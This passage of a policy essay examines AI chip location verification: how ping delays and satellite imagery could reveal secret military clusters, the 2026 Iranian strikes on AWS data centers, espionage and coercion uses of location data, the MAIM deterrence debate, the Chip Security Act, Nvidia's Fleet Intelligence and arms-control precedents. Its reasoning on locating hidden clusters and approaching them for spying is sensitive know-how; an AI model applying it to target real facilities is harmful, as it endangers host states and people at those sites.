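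If the chips respond, their response delays might place them somewhere within 1,250 square km of city and suburbs. That doesn't give an analyst an address, but it greatly narrows the search. If the chips first responded in March, for example, the analyst can check the previous winter's satellite images of every base and government building in that area for about 5 MW of new cooling, generators or power equipment. If only one military building fits, the analyst can infer both the chips' address and their likely purpose. A government fearing an attack would worry about this most.

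Epoch AI already uses sequences of images to date the construction of commercial data centers, so part of this method works in practice. Those sites were far larger, though, and nobody was trying to hide them. The search would also fail if the military used a hall that already had enough power and cooling.

If the cluster is air-gapped, the verifier has no delays to measure and so no area to search. It knows only that a group of chips isn't responding and who bought them. A registry with street addresses would remove that protection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping AI data centers out of sensitive military facilities because they would be so hard to inspect there. A government that followed this advice would make its clusters easier to verify but lose the security and secrecy of a base.

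#### Government work in a rented data center

Suppose a defense ministry rents 3,000 chips in an ordinary commercial data center that holds 50,000. The cloud company already publishes the address in its brochure. The registry lists the cloud company as the buyer, and the chips respond to a timing check the same way whoever is using them, so neither would reveal that the ministry is there.

Better images wouldn't show who uses a data center either. Epoch AI's public directory entry *Google Omaha* lists the site's power (237 MW), its capacity (199,000 H100-equivalents) and four types of Google-designed chips, but marks the named user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Epoch AI has said that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show who uses it or how much they use it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing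 power without something like a know-your-customer rule, which would require cloud companies to identify their customers. Such a rule would threaten the ministry's secrecy far more than a location check would.

The location check becomes a problem if the ministry decides its work is too sensitive for a connected network. The cloud company then isolates the 3,000 chips, and they all stop responding on the same day, while the other 47,000 in the building keep responding. The verifier has the building's address and the serial numbers of the chips that stopped. It might suspect a fault at first, but after a few months it would have good reason to think that an unusually secretive customer was using those chips, and it would know how many there were.

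## How could a map of computing sites be used for attack, espionage or coercion?

A rival's knowledge of a cluster does little harm to the host state unless the rival can act on it. The rival might bomb the site, spy on it or threaten it to win concessions, and location data would help with each to a different degree. Iran bombed and threatened data centers in 2026, but it didn't need chip location checks to find them.

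### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Before sunrise the next day, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, says it is unclear whether that drone narrowly missed the data center or was heading for something else.

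The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage. AWS splits each region into "availability zones", groups of one or more data centers, so that customers can keep running if one zone fails. Two of the UAE region's three zones went offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Eight weeks later, AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected recovery to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Some of the loss looks permanent. Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting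 Customer Data*, quotes a September update in which AWS said it could not restore access to data at the damaged sites.

Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had deliberately hit the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in helping the enemy's armed forces and intelligence services. Just Security says it is unclear how a drone strike would identify anything, and points out that the law requires an attacker to establish what a target is before attacking it.

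*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, offers more plausible motives. The strikes hurt the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest, put pressure on American technology companies and disrupted daily life. RUSI thinks Iran very probably hit the UAE sites on purpose but is highly unlikely to have known whether the American or Israeli military used them. The US military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence work, but there is no public evidence that any of this work ran in the three damaged buildings. Just Security notes that American rules generally require cloud contractors to keep military data inside the United States or on US bases, unless an official authorizes an exception.

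None of these accounts explains exactly how Iran found the buildings or ties the strikes to chip location checks. Iran had easier ways to find them. Kahn describes data centers as sprawling, visible complexes. Iran also has a satellite, Khayyam, whose images show details as small as 0.7 meters. The Space Review considers it highly likely that Iran used such images to target US military facilities in the region. A large commercial data center would be easy to see at that resolution.

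The strikes therefore show that a state will bomb data centers, but they are not evidence that location checks make this more likely. They also show that an attacker may not care much what the computers are doing, since one who wants to frighten investors can hit any well-known American data center.

### What an attacker would still need

Before attacking a secret military cluster, a rival has to learn that it exists, find it and decide that destroying it is worth the likely retaliation.

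A search area of 1,250 square km is much too large for the rival to target the connected cluster of 4,000 chips on a military base. The rival would need other evidence to identify the building, unless it could read the address in the chip registry.

An American export check would give the location data to the United States, but the government most likely to bomb a military base may be a hostile neighbor of the host country. That neighbor would have to steal the data or persuade someone to share it. Under a treaty between rivals, the state verifying the locations could also be the possible attacker.

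A data center is hard to protect once an attacker knows which building it is in. An attack on its cooling or power equipment can stop the chips without destroying them. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) says that reinforced buildings, underground construction and air defenses are available but expensive, and may not reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones. A government that can't afford to defend every site has more reason to keep a few secret.

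Location reports would be of limited use during a war, because the host state would presumably block the checks as soon as the fighting started. Any reports that did get through could show that a cluster had moved, or how many chips stopped responding after a strike, though a power cut would also stop undamaged chips from responding. Data collected in peacetime poses a more lasting danger, because a cluster that needs 5 megawatts can't be moved into just any empty building.

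Evidence about who uses a site can also change its legal status. Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker may target a data center only if the center contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The prevailing view is that an attacker who is in doubt must treat the center as civilian. A state that keeps its military computing secret gets some protection from that doubt, at least against an enemy that follows the law.

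This could matter a great deal to the ministry that rents 3,000 of the 50,000 chips in a commercial data center. Just Security describes two legal views of such a building. The United States and Israel hold that military use of part of an indivisible object makes all of it a military target, and that the attacker needn't count damage to the civilian parts separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must weigh the harm to civilian servers against the military gain. Under the first view, proof of the ministry's work could make the whole building a lawful target, including the other 47,000 chips. A group of silent chips wouldn't be proof, because the military contribution has to be real and not speculative, but a rival could use it to decide where to look for proof.

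### How a known site helps spies

A spy agency may want a military's AI model, the intelligence reports the model processes, or just a better idea of what the military can do. Brookings lists the main dangers at large American data centers overseas as theft, sabotage and covert access that lets an intruder watch or manipulate AI systems. It names both insiders and foreign intelligence services as threats. A smaller military cluster would face much the same dangers.

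To get any of this, the agency needs access, usually through a person, a network or a supplier. Once it knows a site's location, it can look into the people who work there and the companies that serve it, rather than searching a whole country for people who might be involved in military AI. Some of them may be open to recruitment. Watching the site over time may also reveal which units use it and when the work expands.

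A rough location is more useful to a spy than to a bomber because a spy can take a year to narrow it down. The number of chips and the date they first responded to location checks may help the spy even more than the map. Suppose 4,000 chips first responded in March from somewhere near a capital. Few contractors there will have installed cooling and power equipment on that scale in the previous months, and one of them may have records of the job. The type of chip could similarly lead a spy to the firms that repair it, giving the spy a chance to interfere with equipment or replacement parts.

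Finding the site is easier than spying on it. Kahn notes that data centers have fences, access controls and cameras mainly to stop spying or sabotage by people on the ground, and a military site would normally vet its staff too. The agency also needs someone willing to help or a weakness in the system, and enough time to use either before anyone notices. There is no public case of a chip location check leading spies to a cluster, so this account is inferred from how espionage generally works.

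Espionage could nevertheless be the most likely use of the data. A bombing is a visible act of war, but a host state may never learn that a foreign agency used location reports to find its cluster, and it might keep trusting the cluster for years. Allies could also spy on each other. An American agency that would never bomb an ally's intelligence cluster might still want to know what the ally does there.

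### Threats in a crisis

On April 3, 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video threatening to destroy Stargate, a $30 billion data center campus in Abu Dhabi planned for OpenAI. eWeek's *Iran Threatens 'Annihilation' of OpenAI’s $30B Stargate Data Center in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that Iran would carry out the threat if the United States bombed Iranian power plants and desalination facilities. The video showed what looked like empty desert on Google Maps, then cut to footage of the campus, with the on-screen text "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google."

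The Stargate site was not a secret, but Iran still used its knowledge of the site to make its threat more frightening. Such a threat works only if the other side believes that the attacker can find the target, can hit it and will hold back if it gets a concession. Location data helps show that the attacker can find the target. The March strikes had already helped show that Iran could hit it, which is why *Iran's Stargate Threat* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) argued that the video was more than rhetoric.

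It is hard to tell whether the pressure worked. A ceasefire was in place within days of the video, but it later collapsed, and the war involved many larger pressures than a threat to one campus. The Middle East Institute argues that Iran meant its attacks to scare investors away from Gulf AI projects and that they failed. That verdict may have been too early, because Tangermann cites a Reuters report from September that the UAE was revising its AI data center plans after the attacks.

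A rival that knew the location of a secret cluster could threaten the host state privately. During a border crisis, it might tell the host's negotiators which building the cluster is in, implying that it could attack the building. The host couldn't protest publicly without confirming that the cluster exists. It might back down, or spend money it needs elsewhere on air defenses.

However, the rival can surprise the host with this information only once. After that, the host can protect the cluster, copy its data to another site or start moving the chips. The threat would be most effective in a crisis that lasts days or weeks, because the host would have little time to respond. A bluff based on a 1,250 square km search area might also fail, since the host's negotiators could ask which building the rival meant.

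### Leverage over a state that depends on the chips

The holder of the data may not need to threaten violence to coerce a government. In the earlier example, a government's intelligence service runs 10,000 Nvidia chips in an unmarked building. If that government quarrels with Washington, American officials could block its next order of chips whether or not they know where the first 10,000 are. Remote disabling, if the chips allowed it, would be a separate danger that also doesn't depend on knowing their location.

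Location reports would let officials apply the pressure more selectively. If they could distinguish the intelligence cluster from chips in banks and universities, they could restrict repairs or software support for that cluster alone. A narrow penalty is easier to impose than one that also hurts hospitals and American exporters. If officials had demanded that the government move chips out of the cluster, they could check whether it had done so. They could also hint that they might disclose the cluster's location, which would worry a government with a hostile neighbor.

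A supplier that knows who its customers are can single out one military unit. According to Just Security, Microsoft cut off Unit 8200, part of the Israeli military, from its Azure cloud services in October 2025. The Israeli military had reportedly used Azure servers in the Netherlands to store intelligence, including intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft is a company rather than a rival state, and its power came from controlling the service, not from a map. But it could act against one unit because it knew who its customer was. A chip registry combined with location checks could give a chip exporter some of the same knowledge.

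The United States can also become dependent on host states. Brookings warns that these states could gain leverage over it in a diplomatic dispute if American companies put too much of their computing abroad, because the companies couldn't easily move it back. A Gulf state with several huge American data center campuses could therefore resist pressure over its own military cluster. A poorer country that buys a few thousand chips through a reseller has much less to bargain with.

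### Can exposure keep the peace?

Exposure can harm the host state, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the ability to attack a rival's AI projects could also make war less likely. They call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organization campaigns for the Chip Security Act.

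Their argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. A state that had it alone might develop weapons that nobody else could resist, and its rivals couldn't rely on promises that it wouldn't use them. The rivals would prefer to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin covertly, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers only as a last resort. If every government expects this, none should gain by racing to get superintelligence alone, and each has a reason to accept limits that the others can check.

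Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a rival's project before it finishes, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. It therefore has to know what the rival is building. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that stability would require each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them, and that governments could deliberately increase both.

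Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, include location verification among the measures that could eventually supplement spying. They argue that states would rather be able to see and disrupt each other's projects than race blindly, because a secret and heavily defended project would cause panic. On this view, a government that lets its rival locate its largest clusters gives up some safety from attack but makes the rival less likely to attack out of fear.

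Critics doubt that the rival would see enough to judge progress toward superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centers are poor measures of that progress. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might attack in the mistaken belief that China was rushing to build superintelligence. It might also miss a breakthrough that came from better algorithms and needed few extra chips. Arnold's example of such a breakthrough is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that surprised American officials and cost much less to develop than leading American models.

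Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers with or without MAIM, and that verification would reduce them. That is a fair answer to the claim that MAIM causes the problem, but it doesn't show that location data would solve it. A timing check doesn't show what the chips are doing, so it would help a rival attack more than it would help the rival judge whether an attack was necessary.

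The critics also question whether the threat would work. Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as by having rivals destroy it, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined state would be slowed by having to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that smaller acts of sabotage could warn it before anyone resorted to bombing. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group worried about human extinction from AI, accepts that states will respond to a rival's progress. But it finds the proposed red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and doubts that sabotage could reliably stop that progress.

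*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if data centers become better at resisting covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile threats alone, which it considers dangerously unstable. Physical location matters most in this situation because missiles have to be aimed at a physical target, unlike cyberattacks, which need access to the network.

The war with Iran has made one part of MAIM harder to apply. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But after the March strikes, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told the Guardian that data centers in the Middle East might need missile defense. A rival could see this as preparation for a bid for dominance or as ordinary caution after the attacks on AWS.

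Even if the theory is right, it gives little reassurance to most states subject to export checks. MAIM relies on rivals seeing each other's projects, while an export check shows the United States the chips other countries have bought without showing those countries American chips. The theory also concerns projects with billions of dollars of hardware, which satellites can already find. A hidden cluster of 4,000 chips is very unlikely to be a bid for superintelligence, so exposing it would do little to reassure a rival but could still help the rival attack it.

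## Who would hold the location data, and what do current rules say?

A hostile neighbor can use location records against a host state only if it can get them from whoever keeps them. That could be the chip maker, a government agency or an international body. Nvidia already runs monitoring software on some of its customers' chips. A bill called the Chip Security Act would give the US Commerce Department, which includes BIS, the power to keep a record of where exported chips are. No international body yet keeps such a record for AI chips.

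### The Chip Security Act

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with seven cosponsors from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which is responsible for export controls, approved the bill on March 26, 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reported a vote of 42-0.

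The committee's version gives the Secretary of Commerce one year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered AI chip exported to a foreign country or transferred within one. The mechanism has to show reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main passages and notes that the original bill allowed only 180 days. (Rehman is not a lawyer and wants the checks sooner.)

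Huizenga offered a revised text in June as an addition to the annual defense bill. This version, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), defines a destination of concern as any country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, plus any other country the Secretary adds. It permits several kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits at the approved site
- periodic statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for
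- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark
- any other method that the Secretary thinks gives significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The bill calls the company statements "attestations", but they are ordinary assurances that don't involve a chip's secret key. They would expose the least, because Commerce could accept them without receiving any timing data. But an American company that gives one has to keep continuous control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. A foreign intelligence service is unlikely to give an American company that much control over its cluster. The Secretary could also accept statements from another entity judged reliable, which might help a close ally.

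The mandatory check covers only whether a chip has gone to a forbidden country, so a country-level location would be enough. But the June text also lets the Secretary keep a record of every covered chip, with its location and current user. The text doesn't define "location", so the record could contain a country or a street address. To compile the record, the Secretary could demand information from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security, which might include the firm that guards the data center.

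For the intelligence service with 10,000 chips in an unmarked building, this optional record is more dangerous than the mandatory check. Laiba Rehman would make the record mandatory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty.

#### Who has to report, and what

Under the March text, Commerce must write a rule requiring someone to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. That person first gets a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. The rule also covers evidence of tampering. Under the June text, the rule "may" include this reporting duty but does not have to.

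Such a rule could put the most secret sites in BIS's files. If Commerce relied on pings everywhere, an air-gapped military cluster would fail every check because it can't respond to them, while chips in an ordinary commercial data center would pass and needn't generate a report. Commerce could avoid this by accepting audits for air-gapped sites, since the June text lets the mechanism vary by region and owner.

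The June text doesn't settle who would have to report. It directs the Secretary to ask the public who that should be and how they should share the information securely. A chip maker might therefore keep all the timing data and send BIS only the failures, or it might have to send everything.

The official cost estimate suggests that companies would do most of the work. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. That would cover writing the rules, processing licenses, finding unlicensed exporters and preparing reports to Congress. Avellar and Grunewald's budget for a landmark network alone started at $2.5 million a year, which is more than the total BIS cost estimated for most of those years. The estimate doesn't mention the cost of protecting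 a database of locations, so either the budget office didn't expect Commerce to build one soon or it left out a significant expense.

#### What the bill keeps confidential

The June text protects the records mainly by applying a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That section requires officials to withhold export licensing, reporting and enforcement records from the public unless the Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. But it also gives the relevant committees of Congress access on request and requires federal agencies to exchange information they need for enforcement. A newspaper therefore couldn't get a list of clusters in Malaysia through a freedom-of-information request, but the section doesn't bar American intelligence agencies from seeing it.

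The bill also requires the Secretary to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks, but only when developing "enhanced" mechanisms, which might not arrive until four years after the bill becomes law. For the mechanisms due in the first year, the Secretary has a looser duty to consult security and privacy experts and take their comments into account.

A host state's own laws may give it more protection. The June text requires Commerce to explain how its rules would work in countries with data privacy or data localization laws, which can require companies to keep certain data inside the country. Commerce must be flexible if those laws call for a different approach. A government could try to use that flexibility to keep detailed location records at home and send Washington only the result of each check.

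It would have little other recourse. The Secretary can waive the requirements only on certain grounds, which include harm to American competitiveness and national security but not a foreign government's wish for secrecy. The bill also carries over export-control decisions' exemption from most of the ordinary rules for challenging US agencies in court. None of the requirements apply to chips inside the United States, so the record would not include American clusters at home.

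### Its place in the defense bill

The Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than 50 years. By July 2026, lawmakers were trying to add three chip export measures to that bill, and Beijing was objecting that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

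Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and only Scott's approval was still needed.

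House Republicans then published the text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8. RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a short report by the Russian state news agency, describes new export limits. Shipments of certain chips to China and Macau couldn't exceed half the volume shipped to users in the United States, and Commerce would have to refuse every license to export the most advanced chips to companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran. The report doesn't mention location checks, but a summary this short could easily have left them out.

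As of December 9, the Chip Security Act was not law. The agreement among congressional leaders makes its inclusion in the defense bill likely, but news reports don't confirm it or show which version of the reporting duty survived. If the president signed the June version at the end of 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress a report on possible mechanisms by about the end of July 2027 and propose rules by late September. The requirement itself would take effect by the end of 2027.

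### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On November 30, 2026, without waiting for Congress to act, Nvidia announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence software for "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. As worded, the requirement doesn't cover American cloud companies' data centers abroad or governments that run their own chips.

*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and that the announcement particularly affects Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore. A provider that refuses to join the monitoring program could lose business. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud companies in the region have to join to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

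When Nvidia first described the software in December 2025, it called the service optional. A program on the customer's servers would send readings about each machine to an online portal hosted by Nvidia, where the customer could view them by site. The readings included power use, how busy the chips were, temperature problems and errors. Nvidia said the program could read this information but couldn't change how the chips ran. It also planned to publish the program's code so customers could check what it sent.

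These readings show whether a chip is in use, which a timing check alone does not. Suppose the defense ministry rents its 3,000 of the 50,000 chips in a commercial data center from a neocloud. If those 3,000 chips suddenly ran at full power during a border crisis while the rest followed their usual pattern, an analyst with the readings might guess who was using them. This scenario is speculative, and there is no public case of anyone using the data this way.

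It is less clear what data would reach the US government. In its November release, Nvidia described the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. This suggests that customers would show BIS their results on request, and that BIS would not have a permanent connection. Nvidia didn't specify in that description how long it keeps the readings or which other agencies could ask for them. Nvidia also announced a new national security team, which will work with the US intelligence community. A foreign defense ministry would have reason to ask whether that team would see customers' location data, though the announcement doesn't mean that it would.

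The program currently covers just over 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in the count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Even so, it shows that a voluntary tool can become a condition of doing business in less than a year, without any new law.

### China's complaint about the H20

China had accused Nvidia of having tracking technology well before the company announced Fleet Intelligence. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, said it had summoned Nvidia over security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It told Nvidia to explain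 the risks and hand over supporting documents.

Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial, in which he said the chips also had no kill switches or spyware.

The regulator published no technical evidence for its accusation, and it may have had commercial motives. Only weeks earlier, Washington had agreed to let H20 sales resume, while Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy more Chinese chips. Nvidia's denial is also consistent with its later release of Fleet Intelligence, which is software that the owner knowingly installs rather than a hidden feature of the chip. But that distinction will matter less to an owner who would lose access to Nvidia's partner program by refusing the software.

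The Chip Security Act would give Beijing a stronger case. Its requirement applies to exports to any foreign country, so it would cover chips that China buys legally. To address fears of remote shutdown, the June text states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid one and leaves the Secretary's other enforcement powers unchanged.

### Who could compel or steal the records?

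The H20 dispute shows that a chip maker may face demands from more than one government. China could summon Nvidia and ask for documents because Nvidia wanted to keep selling there. A government with similar leverage could ask for records of chips in a neighboring country. Nvidia could refuse, but it might then lose a large market, and the neighbor might never find out what Nvidia decided.

American officials have more direct powers. They can serve a US company with a subpoena or a court order, and the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American communications and cloud companies to hand over data they control even if they store it abroad. That law may not cover a chip maker's location records, but this might not matter under the Chip Security Act, because the Commerce Department could demand whatever it needed for its own record.

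If Commerce held the data itself, no foreign court or regulator could easily force it to hand the data over. But the host state would have to trust every American agency that might receive the data, and every later administration. The United States could also share the data with an ally that is the host's rival.

An international body would be harder to force to hand over an address, because such bodies usually have legal immunity for their files, which protects them from orders by members' courts. But under a treaty between rivals, a potential attacker would itself be a member, probably with its own nationals on the body's staff. The proposed treaty on superintelligence limits this risk by leaving the complete sales records with each country's own authorities. Each state would then have to trust its rival to check those records honestly, which is the problem that verification is supposed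 to solve.

Hackers have already targeted all three kinds of custodian. Nvidia confirmed in 2022 that intruders had taken employees' credentials and some of its confidential information. The Washington Post reported in 2006 that BIS had to replace hundreds of computers after an attack through Chinese servers. In 2023, hackers linked to China got into the email of the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. In 2018, the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers caught trying to hack the international chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague. None of these cases involved chip locations, but the hackers in the last three probably worked for the kind of government that would want a map of a rival's clusters.

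The entries below are judgments about how each arrangement would probably work.

| Custodian | What it would probably store | Who could compel disclosure | Whom the host state must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Chip identities, delays and perhaps usage readings | The US government, and others that control an important market | The company and the governments it depends on |
| US Commerce Department | Failed checks, and possibly every chip's location and user | Congress; other US agencies could ask for it | The current US government and later ones |
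| International body | Declared sites and samples of chip records | Probably no single state | The staff and the other members, including rivals |

The data a thief could take depends more on what the custodian keeps than on who the custodian is. A company that deleted each delay after checking it and kept only "passed" would have little worth stealing, while one that kept five years of delays would have a history of when each cluster appeared and moved. The June text sets no limit on how long anyone may keep the data.

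### The argument over leaks and surveillance

Industry groups have attacked the bill partly on practical grounds. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, the congressman behind the on-site sentinel idea, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, though they never put anything in writing. *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia didn't respond to the outlet's questions. Less than three weeks later, it decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes it hard to argue that no such system can work, though no one has yet shown that the software can stop a determined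 smuggler.

The security objection is stronger. Critics, including the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy group in Washington, worry that a feature meant to protect chips could give attackers a new way in. Any software that answers outside messages can have flaws, and a flaw in software that every exporter had to use would affect many data centers at once.

Supporters reply that a timing check alone doesn't touch the customer's files, and under the June text the bill can't be read to require weakening a chip's cybersecurity or changing its hardware. Neither point addresses the risk that an attacker could steal the location records from the custodian without breaking into any chip.

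The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Foundation for American Innovation, which both campaign for the bill, quote accuracy figures of about 50 and 60 miles. Accuracy that coarse could answer that worry, since a thief who knew only that a chip was somewhere in an area that size would still have to search widely for it. But those figures apply to pings, and the optional record could hold an address that the exporter supplied. Supporters who want precise records for a future treaty also can't reassure host states by saying the location data is imprecise.

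Critics also fear that officials will find new uses for the data. A check built to catch smugglers could also help the U.S. government watch friendly governments or decide which customers to punish in a trade dispute. Supporters can point out that the exporter and BIS already know a good deal about who buys these chips, and that owners might get looser export controls in return. The bill asks Commerce to recommend whether it could relax those controls for chips that carry security mechanisms. A cloud company in Malaysia, for example, might accept a location check if it could then buy more chips with less paperwork.

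That bargain is less attractive to the intelligence service with the unmarked building. It already has its 10,000 chips, and the sales record doesn't include their location. If their current address were in a foreign government's database, the service would have given up that secret in exchange for easier access to its next order.

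## What does arms control show about states disclosing sensitive sites?

Like the intelligence service with the unmarked building, a state that wants to prove it is keeping an arms control agreement may have to reveal things that would help an enemy attack it. This problem, called the transparency-security trade-off, has blocked many arms control agreements. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union eventually told each other where their nuclear missile bases were.

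### Why monitoring can make a deal impossible

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so often refuse to let their rivals inspect them. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals should both gain by agreeing not to build them. The usual explanation for why they don't agree is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state can remove that fear by allowing inspections.

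In their model, one state could secretly develop a new weapon, and its rival wants to prevent this. In each round, the rival either makes an offer on the issue in dispute or takes costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or its own arms build-up. The first state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept the offer, and then whether to pay for a secret attempt at the weapon. Without a deal, it makes the attempt, and the rival may pay to counter it. A deal saves both states these costs, and the savings can fund a reward for not arming.

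That reward prevents cheating only if a cheat is likely enough to lose it. If future gains count as much as present ones, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds in a given round, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that hasn't succeeded. S is what the deal saves, k is the cost of an attempt, and G is how much better off the state would be if it got the weapon than if its rival caught it cheating. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

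In an invented example, S is 20, G is 100, k is 2 and λ is 10%. Cheating is then worth 8, and monitors must catch one in three failed attempts to deter it. If the state could arm twice as fast, making λ 20%, cheating would be worth 18 and monitors would have to catch almost nine in ten failed attempts.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If the rival's spies and satellites already meet it, the two states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the state has to admit monitors, who may also learn where it is weak. If they learn enough, the rival would do better to attack than to keep the deal. Suppose that in the example this happens once monitors can catch half of all failed attempts. The slow-arming state can still make a deal, because any detection rate between a third and a half satisfies both sides. But monitoring strict enough to reassure the fast-arming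 state's rival would also make an attack worthwhile, so those two states can't make a deal.

The model implies that a deal would always be possible if monitors learned nothing useful for war, however tempting the weapon. The trade-off is worse when the banned activity is small, quick or easy to mistake for something civilian, because monitors then have to look in more places. It is also worse when the same sites hold other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material, which takes a few large plants, with a ban on turning that material into weapons, which could happen at many military bases and look like ordinary explosives testing. A cluster of 4,000 chips on a military base is more like a site for making weapons than a large nuclear material plant.

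### Warships, missiles and the fear of inspectors

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries, though that figure doesn't show how much of that spending resulted from the trade-off.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them and the naval treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory making civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Monitoring them would have required inspectors, which Britain refused. Its navy feared inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were, a shortage one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France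 might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. A government could have the same reason to hide a military AI cluster that is smaller than its rivals assume.

The Soviet Union worried more directly about being attacked. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman cite a secret 1963 paper prepared for the US arms control agency. It concluded that Moscow's main objection to inspections was military, because access to Soviet territory might give the Americans "additional target information" for a strike on Soviet forces. The two sides discussed freezing their missile numbers in 1964 but couldn't agree on inspections, which some American officials privately disliked too. By 1972 the two governments could count missile launchers by satellite, and they signed the SALT I agreements without inspections. Because silos and submarines were visible to satellites, the agreements limited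 them rather than the missiles themselves.

Satellites couldn't reliably track intermediate-range missiles, which moved on vehicles, often at night. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anytime and anywhere. American officials later realized that this would let Soviet inspectors demand entry to almost any American factory, including one that made breakfast cereal, and nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal.

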